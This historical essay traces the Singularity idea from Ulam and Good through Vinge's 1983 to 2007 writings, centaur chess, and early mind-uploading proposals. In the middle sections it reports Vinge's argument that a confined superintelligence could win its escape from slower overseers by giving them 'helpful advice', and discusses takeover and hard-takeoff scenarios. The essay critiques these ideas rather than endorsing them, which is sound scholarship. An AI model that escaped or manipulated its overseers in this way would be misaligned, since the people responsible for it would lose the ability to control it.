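# The technological Singularity and the idea of merging humans with machines, from the 1980s to 2026

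## What does "the Singularity" mean, and what came before Vinge?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical future point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast, or too strange, for people to predict. This intelligence could be a computer, a network of computers and their users, or people with technologically improved minds. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the term well known in the 1980s and 1990s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later used it for a future in which humans merge with their machines. Both drew on earlier work. Since the 1950s, mathematicians had been writing about technology advancing too fast for human affairs to keep up, and about machines more intelligent than their makers. Other researchers, with rather different aims, had been designing computers to help people think.

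### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where an equation goes towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*. Physicists use the same word for the centre of a black hole, where their equations fail. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, traced the technological metaphor to the black hole. The centre is surrounded by the event horizon, a boundary from which light cannot escape, so nobody outside can see in. Strictly, an unforeseeable future resembles the event horizon rather than the singularity.

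Ulam (1958) applied the word "singularity" to human history before Vinge did. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his late friend, the mathematician and computing pioneer, he recalled a conversation they had about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These trends seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not continue in its familiar form.

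Later writers have relied heavily on that single sentence. It is Ulam's undated paraphrase, and it leaves unclear which of the two men chose the word. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957, Ulam (1957) said the draft was "written in haste", though there would be time for changes. The sentence also doesn't mention thinking machines, and Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, conceded that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Von Neumann's own published work suggests the same. In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) described a crisis in which the world had become too small and too badly organised for the technical progress taking place in it.

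### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea of machines overtaking people has a different source. In 1951, Alan Turing suggested that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism for this.

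*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

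The proviso is odd because Good wanted the machine itself to explain how to control it, so people would have to trust its advice before they could check it independently. He offered no method for making the machine docile. He did recognize that it might do harm as well as good. He valued it at a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes but added that "the sign is uncertain", and he allowed that the human race might become redundant.

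The argument also has a gap. By definition the machine designs better than people do, but that doesn't establish how much better each successor will be, or whether each improvement will be harder to find than the last. Good had been more cautious a few years earlier. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) considered a ceiling on machine intelligence, thought it unlikely, and guessed 1978 for the "explosive development in science" that would follow if there were none. By 1965 he claimed only that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without such a machine. He pictured it as a very large artificial neural network, good with language, that learns partly from positive and negative reinforcement, and this description has held up better than his dates.

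### Three meanings

By 2007 people were using "the Singularity" for at least three different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, distinguished them that year in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group he had helped to found. He described a modest and a strong version of each.

Accelerating change is the claim that advances in technology speed up further advances, so people who judge by their own past underestimate how much the future will change. In its strong form, the claim is that progress follows a smooth, usually exponential curve, which forecasters can use to predict when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky listed Kurzweil among the advocates of accelerating change.

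The "event horizon", an idea Yudkowsky credited to Vinge, is a limit to prediction. Once minds better than ours are shaping events, the future becomes different in kind from anything people have known. In its strong form, the claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superior mind would do requires being equally clever. Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. To know where it would move, you must play at its level. But the same example shows that the strong form goes too far, since a spectator who can't guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still make a sensible bet on who will win.

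The intelligence explosion is the loop Good described, in which improved minds go on to make further improvements to minds. In its strong form, each gain leads, on average, to more than one further gain of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. This form of the process produces superintelligence, a mind far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field, before it reaches any physical limit.

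Yudkowsky observed that the modest claims support one another, but the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, suppose a forecaster extends today's curve for computer chips to 2099, well past the arrival of superhuman AI. This forecaster claims to see beyond the event horizon and assumes that the new minds will improve chips no faster than human engineers did.

Even the modest claims are logically separate. Computers could improve at a growing pace for a century while people did all the design work. That would be acceleration without an explosion, and the results would not be especially hard to foresee. A single superhuman machine that needed fifty years to design its successor would baffle us without speeding anything up. An explosion could begin after decades of stagnation, then stop a little above the human level and leave the world much as it was, except for better engineers. So evidence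 for one claim does not automatically support the others. We can't tell from a chart of computing costs, for instance, whether machines will start to redesign themselves.

### How a process can run out of time

Good's loop and steady exponential growth are easy to confuse, and a little arithmetic separates them. Suppose that a machine designs its successor in two years and that the successor thinks twice as fast. If the next design needs the same amount of thinking, the successor finishes it in one year, the machine after that in six months, and so on. The design times form a series with a finite sum:

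2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 / (1 − 1/2) = 4 years

Infinitely many generations fit into four years. A new machine that is ready after *t* years is 4/(4 − *t*) times as fast as the original, and this ratio grows without limit as *t* approaches 4. Under steady exponential growth, by contrast, every doubling takes two years.

| Generation | Speed (start = 1) | Design time, if it halves at each step | Years elapsed, if it halves | Years elapsed, steady doubling |
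|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 year | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 months | 3.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 34 hours | 3.996 | 20 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 2 minutes | 4, less 2 minutes | 40 |

The steady curve also reaches a million, but on any date one cares to name its value is finite. It has no last day.

The four-year result depends on strong assumptions, including that the work never gets harder. If each design takes twice as much thinking as the one before, the doubled speed cancels the extra work, every generation takes two years, and growth is exponential. If each takes one and a half times as much, the total comes to eight years. If each takes three times as much, every generation takes longer to arrive than the last. In this model, generations arrive faster and faster only if difficulty grows by less than a factor of two each time. Whether it does is an engineering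 question that can't be settled by defining intelligence.

Every part of the cycle must also speed up. A fixed delay of even one month per generation, for an experiment or a factory, sets a minimum design time, and growth settles towards one doubling a month, which is astonishingly fast but still exponential. Real cycles do contain such delays. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, the loop through better AI software has the shortest lag, the time to train a new model, and the loop through chip production has the longest, the time to build new factories. The machines must also do the design themselves, since human engineers do not double in speed. Finally, there must be no physical limit, though in reality there must be one. The sensible reading of the four-year mark is that the model has broken down by then, which is all that a singularity means in mathematics.

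A real forecast of this shape came due in November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted them with the formula

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / *τ*^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *τ* the number of years left until late 2026. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost the same curve as the machine's 4/(4 − *t*). The reasoning was similar too. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at protecting itself and may grow faster. The fit was good, with a typical error of about 7 per cent across two millennia, and it put infinite population at Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years.

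Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, found that the formula matched actual population figures until the 1990s. The population was about 8.3 billion as the date approached, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, objects that the forecast was tongue-in-cheek, and von Foerster and colleagues did go on to discuss a "peoplo-stat" that would hold births down to the level of deaths. Even if the forecast was a joke, it is a useful caution, because the feedback seemed to hold for some two thousand years and then stopped, and the formula's close fit gave no indication of when that would happen.

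### Computers as partners

Until the ultraintelligent machine arrived, Good wrote, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from people and machines in a very close, "symbiotic" relationship. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, had already used the word for the same idea in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larva feeds inside the fig, and neither species can live without the other.

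His evidence was a study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tracked what he did during the hours he regarded as work, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. In one case he spent several hours putting six experiments on speech into comparable form, then needed a few seconds to see the answer. He admitted that the sample was inadequate, but he drew from it a division of labour in which people would set goals, frame hypotheses and judge results, and computers would search, calculate and plot.

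Licklider saw symbiosis as a temporary stage, though a glorious one. He conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," he added.

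In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted to increase people's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. He treated the person as one part of a system that also included artifacts, language, methods and training, so a better computer would achieve little without new working habits. As an example, he described an architect designing a building on a hillside, working at a screen three feet across. A computer "clerk" redraws the view as the design changes and works out that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

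Engelbart's research strategy was to pursue the quickest gains first, then use the added ability to pursue the next ones, so he proposed starting with tools for computer programmers. This is the feedback loop Good described, except that a human remains part of it. Because that human still learns in small steps and thinks at the speed of neurons, the arithmetic above suggests that Engelbart could hope for large and continuing gains, which he compared with the progress of travel since the horse and the sailing boat, but not for runaway ones. Vinge later called this whole approach intelligence amplification and counted it as another path to the Singularity.

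### Rebuilding the body

The British physicist J. D. Bernal had already imagined replacing most of the body, which Licklider and Engelbart left as it was, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). In what he called a fable, a physiologist breaks his neck and must choose between his body and his life. Surgeons keep his brain alive on fresh blood and connect its nerves to apparatus that carries messages in and out. In time, people routinely have the operation after 60 to 120 years of ordinary life. The brain sits in a short, rigid cylinder and has mechanical limbs and senses for infrared, X-rays and radio. Wires or radio then link brains together, so that several minds work as one, and this joint mind outlives its individual members.

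Bernal's scheme required neither a computer nor an artificial mind. He gave it "about an even chance" and thought it might divide humanity into two species, with the unaltered one living on Earth in a well-run "human zoo". The novelist Olaf Stapledon acknowledged the book's influence in 1937, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D*, and science-fiction writers drew on it for decades.

Later writers use separate names for ideas that Bernal combined. A brain–computer interface (BCI) connects a computer to the brain, reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. The nerve connections Bernal described were an early version of this idea, with machinery in place of the computer. Uploading means moving or copying a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Bernal did not go that far, but he thought synthetic parts could replace brain cells without breaking the continuity of consciousness.

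Human enhancement means improving healthy people's abilities by any method, including drugs, genetic changes, tools and implants. The same implant is treatment when it restores a paralysed patient's speech and enhancement when a healthy person uses it to type faster. Merger is the loosest of these terms and covers any proposal in which humans and AI become one system, whether through implants, uploading or close dependence. Close dependence requires no surgery, so a claim that humanity will merge with AI is vague unless its author specifies the route.

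## What did Vernor Vinge argue between 1983 and 1993?

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, and in January 1983 he set out the idea in a column of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he called the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He followed it with a novel in 1986 and an essay for a NASA symposium in 1993. In the essay, he argued that nobody could stop the Singularity and listed research that might lead to it more gently.

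### A problem for storytellers

The column predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, after which the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". In the passage that the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* quotes, Vinge took his evidence from his own field. He wrote that science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate honestly to an interstellar future, because superhuman minds would arrive first and writers could not depict what came after. To set a story more than a century ahead, an author needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress.

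In 2001, Vinge explained that he had called that future unknowable because, once a human-equivalent intelligence existed, "the creative impetus would not be from us". In a mid-1990s interview with Kevin Kelly of *Wired* (Kelly, in *Singular Visionary*), he called his vision "very narrow". He said that if people ever made machines as smart as humans, it would be only a small leap to machines smarter than any human, and that would end the human era. His argument depends mostly on that small leap, as Good's did.

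In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge found a way to write about the far future without a nuclear war. His characters can shut themselves inside a spherical field where no time passes, which lets them skip forward in time but not back. Those who come out after a certain date in the 23rd century find the Earth empty. Fifty million years later, a detective investigates a murder among the few survivors. As he questions them, he also collects their theories about where everybody went, though none of them was there when it happened.

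One surviving character objects to calling the disappearance "the Extinction". In a speech that Stephens (2015) quotes in *The Technological Singularity*, the character says that almost every measure of progress had grown exponentially, and that by 2200 people could raise human intelligence itself. By the middle of that century, they could probably achieve any goal that could be stated without contradiction. Fifty years later there would still be goals, but not ones we could understand. Here people improve themselves, whereas in the column Vinge had written about creating other minds.

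Critics have read the ending differently. Stephens thinks that Vinge dismisses war, ecological collapse and aliens as explanations, and that humanity "transcended", though he grants that the characters cannot say what became of it. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* likewise describes an Earth that an evolving humanity has left behind. The 1986 notice in Kirkus Reviews says only that humans "suddenly and inexplicably vanished", which is closer to what the survivors know. Their growth curves and the empty planet are consistent with humanity having either moved on or been killed. One survivor, who has explored the galaxy for thousands of years, found two alien civilisations that vanished in a similar way, but no proof of the cause.

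Vinge also took that last idea seriously outside fiction. He told Kelly that the Singularity might explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other intelligent life. Other civilisations may have destroyed themselves or become too strange to interact with. He leaned towards the second answer, "because I can see us becoming weird".

### Four routes and one analogy

The essay, which Vinge presented in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, describes four routes to superhuman intelligence:

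- Engineers build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network wakes up, together with its users, as a single superhuman mind.
- Links between computers and people become so close that the users count as superhuman themselves.
- Biologists improve the natural human intellect.

Having several routes also made Vinge more confident. This is a weaker reason than it looks, because he said the first three depend on better computer hardware, and he based his dates (no earlier than 2005, no later than 2030) largely on the hardware trend. If hardware stalled for a long time, only the biological route would remain.

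Vinge compared what would follow to an earlier change in evolution. Animals can adapt and sometimes invent, but often no faster than natural selection, because each trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can model the world and test possibilities in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines able to run such trials faster still would begin an era as different from human history as human history is from the life of animals.

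The analogy explains why faster thought matters, but only for problems that a model can settle. A chemist who can't predict how a new molecule will behave has to make some and test it. Such experiments were among the fixed delays that, in the previous section's calculation, reduced runaway growth to ordinary exponential growth.

Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway growth of machine intelligence but not its most disturbing consequence. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of "rabbits or robins or chimpanzees".

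### Why he thought nobody could stop it

Vinge considered that the Singularity might never happen. At a workshop in August 1992, researchers had argued about how much computing power a brain contains. Most of them thought machines with equal hardware were ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people assumed, which could leave the computers of the day short by a factor of ten billion. If they were right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips. The result would look like a golden age but would also be the end of progress.

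Vinge argued that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He reasoned that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the danger and was "in deadly fear of it".

That argument is persuasive about the intermediate steps, each of which benefits whoever takes it, but less persuasive about the final one. Vinge had just denied that a superhuman machine would be anyone's tool, so the first country to build one would not gain a weapon, and governments that all believed this would have a motive to stop together. His argument could still hold if nobody can tell which step is the last, and he did expect the decisive event to surprise even the researchers responsible. He imagined them protesting that all their previous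 models had been "catatonic" and that they were "just tweaking some parameters".

Vinge doubted that people could keep a superintelligent machine confined. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular manufacturing, had proposed surrounding such machines with rules or physical barriers and examining their results safely. In reply, Vinge asked readers to imagine a person confined to a house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also lead to escape.

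At that ratio, five years of plotting by the prisoner take less than three minutes of the masters' time. If a master needs ten seconds to read a message, the prisoner waits almost four months for a reply. The prisoner therefore has ample time to plan each sentence, but learns very little about the people who read it and still depends on them to act. In Vinge's scenario, the masters would be overmatched in any exchange. They could ignore every message, but then they would have no reason to keep the machine.

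Vinge's objection to built-in rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, was economic. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous model. He offered no evidence for the size of this handicap. His argument leaves open the possibility that safe rules exist, since he predicted only that competitors wouldn't use them. His case against a ban rests on the same premise about competition, so anything that weakened the competition would weaken both arguments.

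Vinge thought that if nothing could prevent or contain the Singularity, it might be "pretty bad". Physical extinction was possible but perhaps not the most frightening outcome. Superhuman minds might still want components of roughly human ability, and some of these could be humanlike creatures with a single-minded dedication that in our own time "would put them in a mental hospital". He took comfort in a maxim that he remembered as Good's but could not trace: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He admitted that most of his friends didn't believe in it, because it is so hard to say what the superior party gains.

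Vinge argued that people could influence the Singularity in one way. Because they would start it, they could choose some of its initial conditions. But as with setting off an avalanche, it might not be clear which small nudge was the right one.

### A dog's mind at high speed

The prisoner in the house is an example of what Vinge called "weak superhumanity", a mind of ordinary human quality that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in kind, though he conceded that it was hard to say precisely what that meant. To illustrate it, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would ever produce a human insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours, and the dog would presumably gain experience but not human intelligence.

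Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind. The four-year series in the previous section also describes the weak kind, because each machine only thinks twice as fast as the last. By the twentieth generation, a machine would think about a million times as fast as the first, matching Vinge's prisoner, but it would have had no thoughts that the first machine couldn't have had.

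Weak and strong superhumanity are less separate than Vinge's dog comparison implies. A dog can't study its own brain and redesign it, but a human-level mind with thousands of subjective years to work might be able to. Vinge partly acknowledged this when he added that a dog's mind "cleverly rewired" and then run fast might produce a different result. Weak superhumanity could therefore be a short stage on the way to the strong kind. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech allows and to have pieces of self that can be copied and merged.

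### Intelligence amplification

Vinge observed that people who talk about creating superhuman intelligence usually imagine an AI project. He described an alternative, intelligence amplification (IA), which meant raising people's own ability, as Engelbart had wanted to do. He argued that IA was already under way, often unrecognised by the people doing it, because every improvement in access to information is in some sense an increase in intelligence. He thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test of the time.

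He also thought IA was very likely the easier route. In humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved", so engineers could build on a working mind instead of first finding out what a mind is and then making one from scratch. He knew of one speculative precedent, the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's suggestion that life as we know it began as an adjunct to more primitive life based on growing crystals. On that theory the adjunct went on without the crystals, which makes it an uncomfortable precedent for adding machines to humans.

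Vinge's list of projects began with work that an ordinary computer science department could do. One project was to give people displays and controls for steering searches usually left to machines, such as finding the maximum of a function with many variables. Others were closer collaboration between artists and graphics programs, and computer access away from a desk, which he noted industry was already working hard on. He also thought that systems advising decision-makers should take guidance from them as well as give it. Software for groups might supply something like rules of order, so that a team could separate its members' expertise from their egos. He warned that in politics the same software would enforce the power of whoever wrote the rules.

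Vinge thought the internet, as a joint tool of people and machines, was progressing faster than anything else on the list and might bring about the Singularity first. His example was Usenet, a network of discussion groups where system administrators answered one another's questions. He believed the computer systems of the day would have broken down under their own complexity without this "group mind".

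Vinge also proposed direct links to the nervous system. He saw artificial limbs as the obvious start, because researchers could already make devices that passed signals from nerve to silicon. A slow link to the brain also looked feasible to him, because the brain learns so flexibly that surgeons might not have to choose the exact neurons. Even 100 bits per second, he argued, would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick items from menus. At eight bits per character, that is about two words a second, close to the pace of speech.

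Vinge thought a connection to the optic nerve might carry about 1 megabit per second, ten thousand times as much as a 100-bit-per-second link. But that would require knowing in detail how the visual system is wired and placing "an enormous web of electrodes" with great precision. If the connection had to add to the brain's existing pathways rather than take one over, the problem became "vastly more intractable". To get around this, he suggested having the electrodes in place while a brain was still forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos.

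These difficulties count against his claim that IA is easier. Engineers who start with a human brain don't have to design a mind, but the brain wasn't designed to accept extra parts. The projects that looked easy in 1993 changed what a computer showed its user without modifying the user's brain.

### The chess experiment

One of Vinge's proposals was to let teams of humans and computers enter some chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost all human players in 1993, and he asked how a person might use that power "to get something even better". According to *How To Become A Centaur*, Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to Deep Blue in 1997, played the first game with such a team in 1998. "Centaur" became the usual name for these teams.

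The best-known result came in June 2005, in an online "freestyle" tournament where players could use any help they liked. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that two amateurs from New Hampshire, rated 1685 and 1398, had beaten teams of grandmasters by using three ordinary computers and four chess programs. Some of the grandmasters were rated about 1,000 points higher. With that gap, the standard rating formula predicts that the weaker player, playing alone, would score about one point in 300 games. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) recorded that two entries from Hydra, a specialised chess machine running on 16 and 32 processors, were eliminated before the quarter-finals.

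Centaurs took the highest rank in all eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008, though machines were never far behind, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024). After the second event, the organisers planned slower games so that humans could play "a more constructive role", as the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel explained. A program running by itself on 32 processors won the qualifying stage of the sixth event in 2007 (Nickel, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*).

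By 2014 the human contribution had become hard to detect. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reported that after 18 of 29 rounds of a tournament he directed, centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13 of their 96 games against unaided programs. If the two sides were equally strong, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in ten. Twenty of the 24 wins came with the white pieces, and Nickel concluded that the centaurs' advantage came mainly from exploiting the opening and almost vanished when they gained nothing there. The humans also used up clock time and made mistakes operating the software.

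Shoresh and Loewenstein built artificial centaurs to see where the advantage comes from. They paired Maia, a program trained on human games to play like a good club player, with Leela, which had learned only by playing itself. Whenever the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" program chose between them. When the partners were of similar strength, Maia alone took 40 per cent of the points against a third program and Leela alone took 35 per cent. Together they took 54 per cent under a manager that had learned by trial which partner's move to choose in each position. A much stronger chess program did worse as manager, reaching 50 per cent at best, probably because it judged each move as if it would be playing the rest of the game itself. This result fits the success of the two amateurs, who were poor at chess but may have been good managers.

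The gain shrank as Leela grew stronger, and it disappeared in the more lopsided teams. Yet those teams still got better results than Leela alone when they had an idealised manager that could play out each option in advance. The weaker partner sometimes had the better move, but neither of the realistic managers could identify when.

Correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, has gone the same way. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, described winning the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Strong events now regularly finish with every game drawn. This means that a person can seldom add enough to win, though it doesn't prove that the humans contribute nothing, since all the players have similar programs and chess may be a draw when both sides play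 it well enough. In faster chess, the gap between humans and programs is plain. McShane (2025), in *Man and machine*, reported that a program had beaten Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, by 14 points to 2 despite starting every game a knight down.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, separates augmentation from synergy, which Vinge's proposal did not distinguish. Augmentation means that a person plays better with the machine than without it, and this is still true. Synergy, which Vinge had asked for, means that the team beats both the person and the machine. In chess it seems to have lasted from about 1998 until some time after 2014. The review adds that a much weaker human can introduce errors when choosing moves and still be useful for setting goals or selecting tools.

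The pseudonymous writer Gwern drew a harsher lesson, that no useful combination of human and machine will last more than ten years before the human becomes a liability (reported in avturchin, 2018, *Gwern about centaurs*). In chess, these combinations, known as centaurs, probably stayed useful somewhat longer. One reader objected that chess, with its complete information and fixed set of moves, is a poor guide to other human work. The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to those who had earlier used centaurs as proof that people would always have a place beside the machine.

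### Was it any safer?

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would be a clearly safer path, because humans would take part in whatever came next. By the end of the essay, he was sure only that it might give people more options. An informal reviewer had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". In *Technological Singularity*, the version printed in *Whole Earth Review* that winter, Vinge (1993) made the remark himself.

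Vinge worried about which human traits would be amplified. He argued that humans had evolved over millions of years to see competition "in a deadly light", even though losers in the modern world can often copy the winners or join them. A mind designed from scratch might be far gentler than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

A designed mind might be safer than an evolved one, but Vinge's own premises make this doubtful. Its designers would be competitive humans, and he had argued a few pages earlier that their rivalry would favour the less restrained machine. Even without an evolutionary past, designed minds would still face selection in the market or the arms race.

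Vinge (2005) returned to the problem in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, where he distinguished a soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years, from a hard takeoff, in which it takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious warning. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff. Intelligence amplification (IA) might not slow events down, but it could help researchers keep up with them and retain some control. He also repeated his friend Mike Gannis's case against IA, that people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" and that Gannis himself was the only person who could be trusted to become a god first.

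Vinge accepted the objection, apart from the exception for Gannis. He argued that since nobody could ban secret military research on IA, governments should encourage public research, and that as many people as possible should share the benefits. Wide access answers the charge that IA would create an elite. But everyone carries the baggage, so wide access does less about that problem unless large numbers of amplified people restrain one another. Vinge evidently hoped they would, because he described humanity as a whole as "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom".

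### If no Singularity came

In February 2007 he gave a talk on the opposite assumption. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, still considered the Singularity the likeliest outcome short of catastrophe, but he thought a careful planner should look at the alternatives. He now blamed software for the failure. In 2005 he had offered a mock law for it, in which the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows with the logarithm of the power of the hardware:

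*E* = *k* log *H*

where *E* is the effectiveness of the software, *H* the power of the hardware and *k* a constant. Each doubling of *H* then adds the same fixed amount to *E*. If hardware doubles every two years, its curve climbs exponentially while the usefulness of computers rises in a straight line.

In Vinge's 2007 talk, this leads to an "Age of Failed Dreams". Ever larger software projects collapse, customers stop paying for faster chips that nobody can exploit, and manufacturers slow down even though they have hit no physical limit. By 2040, ageing enthusiasts wander their retirement homes asking where the Singularity is. One consolation would be time to rewrite decades of bad software properly, though Vinge doubts in his notes that this would happen.

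Vinge sketched three longer-term futures. In a "return to MADness", the Cold War's nuclear standoff returns under the stress of environmental damage and could end civilisation. In the "Golden Age", population falls gently, living standards rise everywhere, and long-lived people plan further ahead because they expect to live to see the results. In the "Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly knock civilisation down and it recovers each time, until perhaps one kills everybody. He found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age.

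Vinge's remedy was self-sufficient settlements away from the Earth, and he opposed any major human spaceflight programme that did not first aim to cut launch costs at least tenfold. The Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted the talk, described his main concern as humanity running only one "perilously narrow experiment". With many settlements, each could learn from the others' mistakes. He added that this was not a way to evade the Singularity, which might reach the settlers too.

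## How were the first proposals for mind uploading supposed to work?

Intelligence amplification, as Vinge described it, connected machines to the brain, while uploading would move the mind out of the brain. Novelists had the idea first, but between 1971 and 1994 a few researchers began to treat it as a plan. George Martin suggested freezing brains until computers could read them, Hans Moravec described a surgical operation, and Robin Hanson worked out how cheap copies of people would affect an economy.

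### Martin's frozen brains

Martin, a University of Washington pathologist who helped found the modern study of ageing, published *Brief Proposal on Immortality: An Interim Solution* in a journal of biology and medicine in 1971. *First mind uploading proposal, 1971* (Prisco, 2010) reproduces the central passage. Technicians would preserve people's brains at low temperature, and much later, "nth generation computers" would take over the information stored in them. These people would then join a family of "post-somatic" hybrids, beings that had left the body behind. Martin expected these hybrids to far outpace neurons and so speed up cultural evolution.

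In that passage, Martin gave no method for reading a brain. He assumed that neurobiology and bioengineering would "ultimately provide suitable techniques". That left freezing as the only step anyone could take at the time, which may be why he called the solution interim. The plan would also work only if freezing preserved whatever details of the brain hold a person's memories. Prisco conceded to a commenter that the novelist Arthur C. Clarke had described uploading a few years before Martin, but thought Clarke never tried to go into details.

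Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, a book about extraterrestrial life, objected to any scheme that reads out the contents of a brain and plays them back into a new one. He argued that the new being would be "only a copy" and that the original person would be dead. He thought a gradual transfer might avoid this and gave two examples, one from Moravec and one from Jonathan Boswell, a nuclear physicist. Boswell had suggested implanting many electrodes in an ageing patient's brain and connecting them to a synthetic one. If the patient went blind, he could see through the machine's cameras. Over the years the two brains would come to share the thinking, and the shared mind would carry on when the old brain died.

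### Moravec's operation

Moravec described the operation in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), while he was a graduate student in artificial intelligence at Stanford. A surgeon, "probably a machine", examines a clump of about 100 neurons in the brain of a conscious patient and writes a program that simulates it. The surgeon then connects the program to the rest of the brain through tiny relays. If the patient notices no difference when the relays switch from the clump to the program, the surgeon removes the clump and starts on the next. Moravec put the number of neurons at 100 billion, which makes a billion clumps. At one clump a second, the operation would take about 32 years. A surgeon that worked on 10,000 clumps at a time would need 28 hours, but the patient could hardly test each replacement.

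By the time he published *Mind Children* in 1988, Moravec ran a robotics laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University and had replaced the clumps with whole layers of tissue. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, set out the procedure as follows:

1. A robot surgeon opens the skull under local anaesthetic and places a hand on the surface of the brain. The hand bristles with microscopic instruments, and a cable connects it to a computer beside the patient.
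2. The instruments map the chemistry of the first few millimetres of tissue by magnetic resonance and pick up the pulses passing between its neurons.
3. The surgeon writes a program that models the top layer, gives it the same inputs as the real tissue, and adjusts it until the two sets of outputs match almost perfectly.
4. The patient presses a button. While it is down, electrodes in the hand override the layer's own signals and inject the program's output instead. The patient should feel no change.
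5. When the patient is happy with the result, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the redundant cells and sucks them out.
6. The hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre and starts on the next layer. This continues until the skull is empty.
7. The surgeon withdraws the hand, and the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of darkness, the patient wakes in a new body of the "style, color, and material" of their choice.

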